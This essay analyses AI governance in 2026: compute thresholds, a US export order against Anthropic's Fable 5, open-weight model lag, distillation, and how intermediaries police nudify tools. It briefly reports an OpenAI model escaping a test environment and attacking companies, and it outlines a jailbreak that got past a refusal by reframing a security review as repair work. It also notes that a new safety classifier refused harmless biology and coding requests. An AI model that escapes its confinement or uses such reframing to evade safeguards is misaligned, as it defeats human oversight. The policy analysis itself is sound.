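The European penalty is by far the largest for a big company. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, while a single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. California's law mostly makes developers publish what they intend to do about catastrophic risks and report when something goes wrong. Outsiders can then hold developers to their published plans, but the state doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

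Training compute is a convenient trigger because the developer can measure it before anyone uses the model, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Ansari points out that a developer can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. A capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in one that spends more compute on each answer. The smaller training run would fall below both the European and Californian thresholds.

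Ansari says these thresholds don't address inference. That is right about what triggers the laws, but the duty to report incidents continues after release, so the laws do partly address how people use a model. None of them gave the US government a way to stop a model it considered dangerous, and when it wanted to stop one in June 2026, it turned to export law.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary scheme letting developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing, and officials had until August to work out the scheme's details.

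Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. The researchers' report reached the government, and on Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

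Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone that evening and left its other models running. The letter did not tell it to cut off Americans, but the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality. A French engineer in Boston may have the same kind of email address, bank card and internet connection as her American colleague. Even if Anthropic had guessed correctly for 99 percent of 100 million users, it would have been wrong about a million. Business customers made the problem harder, because their software may send requests on behalf of employees from many countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised such companies to trace every internal tool that could call the models, including automated ones.

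### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

The government's explanation came later, mostly through interviews. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also says Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities.

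A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Nobody has published a record of the calls, so it is hard to know which side is right about them.

Anthropic set out its technical objections the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak was narrow, had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models. It also said no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a government that withdrew models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases.

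The most detailed outside assessment came from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security and reviewed the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. As she explains in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. When they asked Fable 5 to review the code for security problems, it refused. They then asked it to fix the code and, with several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris said these were defensive requests and blocking them would make the model worse at repairing software.

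Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

More than 100 security experts made a similar argument in an open letter, calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*). The signatories know the field, but most had not seen the Amazon paper.

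The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of this jailbreak, but much of it comes from Anthropic or someone it chose. Officials described the danger in much stronger terms but gave few details that anyone could check. The experts' point about other models also implies that the directive could achieve little. If Kimi K2.7 can do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 takes a useful tool away from people who repair software without keeping that ability from attackers.

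### Is using a model an export?

Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately, without public consultation, that it needs a licence. It had used such letters to block chip sales to China. The method is fast, but the underlying law applies to exports, and users of Fable 5 never receive its weights.

Export law treats showing certain technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this covers access to a chatbot. It compares the model with ordinary software, which programmers write as source code and then convert into object code for a computer to run. Giving a foreigner in the United States object code does not count as this kind of export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to learn something about the source code. The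 risk that someone will distil a model from its answers looks similar, and a foreigner who only sends questions receives even less than one who gets object code.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government had at least a plausible case. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer might contain such information. But this argument better supports restricting particular answers about cyberattacks than banning every use of the model, including help with a school essay.

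The letter also applied its licence requirement to foreigners from every country, although one of the provisions it cited concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that combination unprecedented. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

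Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Commerce's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for this kind of letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

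### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, he lifted them on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against the technique in the Amazon report. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, share intelligence about misuse and provide compute for government testing. According to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic describes their view accurately, it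 is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

The fix had a drawback, as Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block more harmless requests during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining that the model refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks than before.

The directive stopped a hosted model extremely fast. Fable 5 went offline on the day the government wrote to Anthropic, whereas Microsoft took seven weeks to act against Unit 8200. But Anthropic could comply only by removing the model from everyone, because the government had defined the forbidden users by something Anthropic could not see. American security teams lost access, as did some of the Anthropic employees who might have been needed to fix the problem.

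Some users could move to a competitor. The Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as proof that customers could not rely on American AI, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Zhipu's shares rose 33 percent, which is better evidence of what investors expected than of how many customers moved.

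A government may need to act within hours if a model is helping someone attack a power grid, which is too soon for a public consultation. But urgency doesn't explain why the letter gave no reasons, or why Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no quick way to appeal. Anthropic got its models back through negotiation. Its earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models made it even more important for the government to show that the decision was based on evidence.

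Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democratic and a Republican congressman introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked a technology company.

### Who chose the first users of GPT-5.6?

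Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to release its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would release them first to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI described this as a short-term step while it and the government developed a process for future releases.

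It is less clear whether officials could reject a customer. Okhodjaev, drawing on press reports, says that two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release and that Lutnick phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against going ahead without approval from agencies beyond Commerce. About 20 organisations received access. The Information, a technology publication, reported that an internal OpenAI memo described the government as approving access customer by customer. General release followed on 9 July, after CAISI finished its review.

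The White House told CNBC that it had not given any approval and that none was needed, because companies make their own release decisions. This is legally consistent with the executive order, but it seems to conflict with Lutnick's statement a few days earlier that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

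*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the GPT-5.6 preview "government-mandated", but no known order required it. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, since its main competitor's newest models were still largely offline. Kessler made the connection himself in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. It is safest to say that OpenAI accepted a government request that would have been risky to refuse, and that officials had some say, perhaps a decisive one, in choosing the first customers.

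### OpenAI and Cursor

A developer can also cut off a customer for reasons unrelated to safety. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor, a popular AI code editor, had been bought by SpaceX, whose AI business competes with OpenAI. OpenAI could do this as a supplier, without a government order.

The plan gave Cursor about 11 weeks to prepare, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the evening the letter arrived. Cursor also offered models from several other developers, so programmers who lost access to OpenAI's could choose another from a menu. A company whose product was built entirely on one developer's model would have to find a replacement, test it and possibly rewrite much of its software before the deadline.

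## How do open-weight models and cheaper training weaken control?

OpenAI can cut off Cursor's access to OpenAI models because they run on computers that OpenAI or its partners control. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Moonshot can't cut Cursor off in the same way because it publishes its weights, and Anysphere can keep using its copy whatever Moonshot decides later.

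Publishing a model's weights removes the developer as a chokepoint. Cheaper training also weakens control through chips and cloud computing, because a model that once took a large data centre to train eventually takes only a few racks of chips that no government monitors.

### What a developer gives up

| Power | What the developer keeps after publication | Who else may have a similar power |
|---|---|---|
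| Terms of use | A licence it can enforce only against users it can find | Cloud companies, through their own terms |
| Account checks and regional limits | Nothing over people who download a copy | Cloud companies that run the model for customers |
| Monitoring | Nothing over private copies | The same companies, if their contracts allow it |
| Changes to the model | New versions, which users can ignore | Whoever runs each copy |
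| Withdrawal | Its own download page | Sites that host models, for future downloads only |

Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection once the weights are public. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Even without modification, the open-weight models AISI tested put up little resistance. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but complied after the testers asked a few more times.

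Most people who use a large open-weight model rent access to it, so the company hosting it can still close their accounts. Governments and businesses can also refuse to use a model. Yeni Şafak reports that two committee chairmen in the House of Representatives called in November 2026 for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure. Such a ban may protect the agencies it covers, but it doesn't affect what anyone else does with the weights.

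Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if they target chips, rented compute and the period before a model's weights are published. They are poorly suited to weights that anyone can download, and American export law generally does not cover published software.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

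A restriction on a hosted model is much less useful when an open-weight model can do the same things. Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding when closed models first reached its score. For example, an open-weight model released in May with a score that closed models first reached in January is four months behind.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the leading models by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

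The American government's testers at CAISI found a longer lag, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI rated one model on its own tests, whereas Epoch's average follows whichever open-weight model is best at the time. Developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

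AISI looked only at cyberattacks. In July 2026 it reported that the best open-weight model it had tested, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On one of these, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. They also lacked active defenders, so they don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

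A run on one of these networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can wait a few months therefore also pays less per run.

Estimates from later in 2026 are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

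These figures show no steady trend. Epoch's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's cyber estimate fell from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven.

### How long can a restriction matter?

If open-weight models are L months behind and a hosted model has been out for m months, a new restriction on it has roughly

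L − m

months before users can download an equivalent. With a lag of four months, a ban that began on release day and lasted a year would be largely pointless for the last eight months. The 30-day government review in President Trump's order of June 2026 fits easily within the lag, as did the 18 days of controls on Fable 5. But if the experts were right that other models could already do what worried the government about Fable 5, the relevant lag was zero.

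An average lag can also be a poor guide to when open-weight models will match one unusually capable model. AISI said its results did not predict how soon they would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose cyber abilities had jumped in April. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, then about to become the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, performed "significantly below" the most recent frontier models.

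AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. But a repair protects only people who have installed it. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It developed the attacks from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

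### Falling training costs

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, for example through better training data or more efficient model design. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a capability now takes 10²⁵ operations to train. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, the number of years until it takes only 10²³ is

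t = log(10²⁵ / 10²³) / log(g) = 2 / log₁₀(g)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²³ operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 1.1 |

Under the assumptions used earlier for cloud providers, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 H100s about 29 days. A run of 10²³ operations would need only 100 H100s for the same time, far below the 758 that trigger the American remote-access rule.

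The calculation assumes that progress is steady, applies equally to the capability in question and reaches every developer. But a company may keep a discovery secret for years, and some capabilities may become cheaper to train much more slowly than others. The calculation also leaves out improvements in chips, which would make the training cheaper still.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which contributes to the low end of Barnett's range, tracked how well language models predicted text between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a margin of error of 5 to 14 months. That is a nearly threefold drop each year. Higher estimates tend to be based on recent models and broader tests. They may also include everything that helps a later developer catch up, such as training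 on a stronger model's answers, which makes progress look faster than it would from better methods alone.

The choice of models to compare also matters. In Epoch's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scores the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the estimated training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall almost 4,000-fold in a year, which is implausible. More likely, DeepSeek was already more efficient in February, or the compute estimates are wrong.

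Such comparisons are still a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which developers to cover. Epoch estimates that eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4.0 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for presuming systemic risk, although the European Commission can designate a smaller model. One of the eight, Kimi K2.5, scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, though the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely. Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 86 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5.

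Regulators therefore have reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Those that want to supervise only the largest developers should raise it. Ansari notes that the compute used for the leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more developers every year, and he cites a proposal to raise the EU's to 10²⁶. Regulators worried about a particular dangerous capability should lower the threshold as training gets cheaper, so that it keeps covering that capability, as Barnett wants.

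### Why running a model takes fewer chips

To train a model, a developer puts trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through it and adjusts the weights as it goes. Someone who runs the finished model only has to process the question and generate the answer. The usual approximations are

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

operations for an answer ≈ 2 × active weights × tokens in the answer

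The active weights are the ones the model uses to process each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about as much computation as generating 44 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each.

A developer also needs thousands of chips at once to finish training within a few months. A user running the model for a small group mostly needs enough memory to hold the weights. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips.

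Even the largest open-weight models fit this description. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on three servers with eight H200s each. These would have cost about $2.7 million in mainland China in October 2026. Most criminals could not afford to buy them, but they could rent them for a few hours. The 24 H200s amount to about 3 percent of the remote-access threshold.

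Epoch found in August 2025 that small models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. Controls on data-centre chips therefore do almost nothing to stop someone with a good home computer from running such models.

### Longer inference and distillation

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe several ways to make a model more capable without training the base model further. One is to use more compute on each answer. They cite a result in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 is one of the eight models below the EU threshold.

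Users can also give a model tools. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown vulnerability in real software. Once someone publishes the design of such a system, others can build it around any suitable model, including one they have downloaded. A developer that tests a model before release cannot foresee everything users will later add to it.

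Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want to keep rules for models and add rules for finished systems, companies and cloud services. They accept that the quality of the base model may remain the main limit on what a system can do. Barnett points out that if a model became dangerous only with an enormous amount of inference, users would need the kind of large cluster that governments can monitor.

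Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, weakens training thresholds more directly. Those answers are often more useful for training than ordinary web pages, so the developer needs less compute. It doesn't have to repeat the expensive training that produced the stronger model, and its own compute total need not include that training. Ansari observes that the EU and the United States have relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check on whether a developer has used distillation or further training to stay below a threshold.

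It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. According to the House report described by Yeni Şafak, federal investigations found developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies to collect answers from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on the practice. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed American models so badly at writing exploits. This is unproven but plausible, since a hosted model that refuses to write exploits gives a distiller few examples to learn from.

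The developer of a hosted model can make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to large-scale attempts in October 2026 by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, an ability that had helped distillers extract the model's reasoning. The US government had not yet put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. Keeping distillers away from a hosted model may also lengthen the lag, so restricting access can gain more time than the average lag suggests.

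Distributed training, which spreads one training job over separate groups of chips, could let a developer avoid rules that apply only to large clusters. Barnett lists several possible responses. Governments could limit the memory of clusters they don't monitor. They could also monitor smaller clusters, but would then have to inspect many more sites. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns, though a skilled developer might disguise them, and intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly.

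### Which losses of control are permanent?

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still stop the development of advanced AI if they decided they had to. He lists 15 developments that would make this harder and rates how reversible each is.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections |
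| Difficult to reverse | Chips spread too widely to track; advances in distributed training; society's dependence on AI |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithmic progress; the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |

Governments could in principle find and recover chips, at great expense, but they could not make researchers forget a more efficient training method. A government also could not prove to a rival that it had deleted a dangerous model, even one whose weights it had never published, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines. Barnett therefore thinks governments have to prevent the training of such models, since controlling who runs them afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters.

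He also argues that nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return lies, because no one knows how many untracked chips are too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends acting early with measures well short of a ban, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and encouraging small customers to rent compute instead of buying it.

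The argument that published weights and methods are permanent is hard to dispute, as PGP's history shows. The argument for acting early is weaker, because it depends on how likely catastrophic models are, which the paper doesn't estimate. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also broad, since it includes models that someone could modify to substantially help build a dangerous successor. If there is no visible point of no return, a government has no clear way to know whether it is acting too early, too late or for no reason. A lasting halt would be more burdensome, because it would require restrictions on research, which Barnett suggests enforcing through regular interviews with researchers.

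### Will the best systems still need concentrated compute?

Those who are less worried point out that algorithmic progress also helps leading developers. A developer with 100,000 chips can use the same efficient method as one with 1,000 and train a much better model. The newest capabilities stay expensive even as older ones become cheap, so the owners of large data centres remain important.

Some evidence for this comes from Chinese developers' loss of access to rented chips, which reportedly led Zhipu to delay its releases (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). The article estimates that tighter limits on compute and distillation could increase Chinese models' lag to nine months. In November, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on a widely used index from Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, although a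 recent change in the index's methods had also lowered the Chinese models' standing. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the lag had not reached nine months by early December, or at least that it depends on the measure.

Whether a lasting lead makes people safer depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, defenders with a better model may find flaws before attackers do, so their lead helps even as attackers improve. But an open-weight model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would be just as harmful after a closed developer built a better one.

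Openness also has safety benefits. AISI, which uses open weights in some of its own work, notes that certain kinds of safety research are impossible without them. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to anyone, and no supplier or government can cut off access to it overnight, as happened to Fable 5's users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's escaped model attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

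Few people want to publish every model or none, so the disagreement over open weights is narrower than it sounds. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that American developers commit to publishing capable models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation, in return for legal protection when they cooperate on security. The evaluators would have to consider both what a model could do when tested and what users could add to it over the following years. A mistake would be permanent, because the developer could not withdraw an open-weight model as it could a hosted one.

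## Do app stores, web hosts and payment firms keep banned AI tools out?

Many "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude, run on open-weight image models that no developer can withdraw. But most people who want such a picture use a website or phone app, whose operator needs a web host, a way to take payment and perhaps an app store listing. Apple and Google ban nudify apps, so these tools are a good test of whether intermediaries can enforce a ban.

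AI nudifiers are easier to study than most misuse of AI, because investigators can find the sites with a search engine. The harm is widespread. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, cites a survey for UNICEF in which 1.2 million children across 11 countries said someone had made a fake nude of them.

### The companies behind the websites

In July 2025 the investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos published a study of 85 nudify websites in Indicator, a publication about online deception. He and a colleague reviewed each site by hand and added data from outside services. There is no register of such sites to sample randomly, so his percentages may not hold for the whole trade.

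The sites' code suggested that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, or 73 percent. Customers could sign in to 53 of the sites with a Google account. Some sites took card payments through PayPal or the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, directly or through an intermediary.

According to Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions*, the study estimated that the sites made up to $36 million a year, not counting sales through the messaging app Telegram. They had an average of 18.5 million visitors a month, which Thred mistakes for a six-month total. Even the top estimate works out to about 16 cents a month per visitor. If a paying customer spends $10, about one visitor in 60 pays, and the rest browse or use the free images that most sites offer.

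Later counts are much higher, but they measure different things.

| Study | Sites | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos | 85 | Six months to mid-2025 | 18.5 million visitors a month |
| Indicator | 10 of the most popular | October 2025 | More than 10 million visits |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 181 | December 2025 to March 2026 | 40.1 million unique visitors a month |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | The 10 most popular of the 181 | December 2025 to February 2026 | 161 million visits, or about 54 million a month |

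The last two rows come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Its ten busiest sites had five times as many monthly visits as Indicator's ten. Traffic is unlikely to have grown that much over one winter, and the institute also counted general image editors and face-swapping sites that lacked safeguards, which many people visit for other purposes. The only like-for-like comparison is Indicator's finding that visits to its ten sites rose 4 percent in the six months to October 2025. Six of the ten still offered Google sign-in, about the same share as in July.

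The institute found its 181 sites through ordinary search engines. Cloudflare served 104 of them, and Vercel, which hosts web applications, served 28. Namecheap registered 65 of the domain names. When the researchers looked closely at 28 of the busier sites, they found at least 12 groups of domains that seemed to share an operator, so there are fewer businesses than websites.

A few companies could therefore disrupt most of these sites, but probably not for long. Cloudflare mainly speeds up sites and protects them from attack, so a site it drops can still run on its own server. Operators could probably replace these services easily, as spammers can with web domains but not with bank accounts. The institute expects operators to move quickly to other providers, and says that hosts and registrars would have to keep acting together for the disruption to last.

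The institute says there is no indication that the infrastructure companies know how these customers use their services. They may not know about individual sites, but Lakatos publicly named Cloudflare in July 2025, and eight months later the company was serving more than half of a larger sample of sites.

Search engines and social networks could make the sites harder to find, but they control only part of the traffic. At the ten busiest sites, 52 percent of visits were direct, such as when a visitor typed the address or used a bookmark. Another 25 percent came from search results, 16 percent from links on other websites and under 4 percent from social media. Some direct visitors must have first found the site through a search or an advertisement, so blocking those routes would reduce traffic more over time than these figures suggest.

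### Payments and the case of Civitai

The institute's automated scan detected Square on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. This is weak evidence of which firms process the sites' payments, because the scan looked for names, logos and code, and the institute didn't check whether the sites could take payments through these firms. The Square count might also include image sites that use the word "square" for the shape of a picture.

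Researchers who followed the payment pages of the 28 sites by hand found card options that led to cryptocurrency firms. At least four of the sites accepted Telegram's in-app currency, which customers can buy through Apple or Google, so some of the money for tools that Apple and Google ban passes through their own payment systems. Because nudify sites already have these alternatives, losing a card processor is likely to hurt them less than it hurt the sellers in the spam studies.

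Card companies had more influence over Civitai, an American site where people share image models and small add-on files that adapt them to a particular style or person. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable models designed to reproduce real people, most of them on model-sharing sites. Civitai's rules forbade sexual images of real people, but the site hosted files that others could use to make such images elsewhere.

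Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025 under pressure from payment companies, but its card processor stopped serving it in May because it still allowed explicit AI images. Within days of announcing the cut-off, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, whether sexual or not. It told users that it had to do this to continue talks with other payment firms, and it also cited new laws on such images.

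The threat to Civitai's income changed its policy within a week, without a court order. Civitai stayed open and still allowed explicit images of fictional characters. But users had saved many of the banned files, and in July 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another large model-sharing site.

The ban made these files harder to find for people who didn't already know where to look. It had no obvious effect on the commercial nudify sites, since traffic to the ten that Indicator tracks rose slightly over a period that included the ban. Their operators may have had their own copies of the models they needed.

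### Three tests of the app stores

The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, tested the Apple and Google app stores three times in 2026. Its researchers searched for apps, installed them and tried them on AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist.

| Test | Search | Apps found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Direct terms such as "nudify", plus a list from CNBC | 47 at Apple and 55 at Google, of which 38 were in both | Apple removed 27 by the project's count (28 by its own); Google removed 31 |
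| April | Seven terms, first ten results for each | 18 of 46 at Apple, 20 of 49 at Google | Apple removed 15, Google 7 |
| October | 14 terms, first 15 results for each, from accounts registered to a 13-year-old | 135 across the two stores | Google suspended apps and restricted searches; Apple tightened its rules |

The January test, the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, found 64 different apps, counting those in both stores once. The project included apps that put a woman in a bikini as well as those that made her naked. It also included some apps because of the sexual templates they advertised, as it did not pay to try them. Somewhat fewer than 64 would therefore produce a fake nude. Both stores removed more than half of the listed apps soon after the project and CNBC contacted them.

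Less than three months later, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* showed that similar apps were still easy to find. About 40 percent of the apps that its searches returned could make a woman appear nude or in very little clothing. In three of the searches in Apple's store, the first result was an ad that Apple had sold for such an app. Autocomplete in both stores also suggested searches that led to more of these apps.

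However, when the researchers retested three apps that had produced nudity in January, they got only bikini pictures. xAI's chatbot Grok, which had caused a scandal in January by undressing women in pictures on the social network X, also refused their requests. But another company's app, which used Grok to generate images, still produced a topless version of a test picture. Its developer said he had not known that Grok could do this and tightened the settings.

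A store that blocks a search term can seem to have removed nudify apps when it has only made them harder to find. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found such apps in both stores in March. In June the same searches no longer returned them, and the institute concluded that the stores had acted. The October test suggests that this was only partly true. By then both stores blocked searches for the four most obvious terms, and Apple blocked a fifth, but the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) still found 135 apps.

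Parental controls didn't keep the apps away from the 13-year-old's accounts either, because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps. Removing an app from the store didn't stop it from working on phones that already had it.

The tests show that similar apps were available after each round of removals. The three counts do not show whether the number of apps rose or fell during the year, because the October researchers used twice as many search terms as in April and tested more results for each. They would have found more apps even if the number available had stayed the same.

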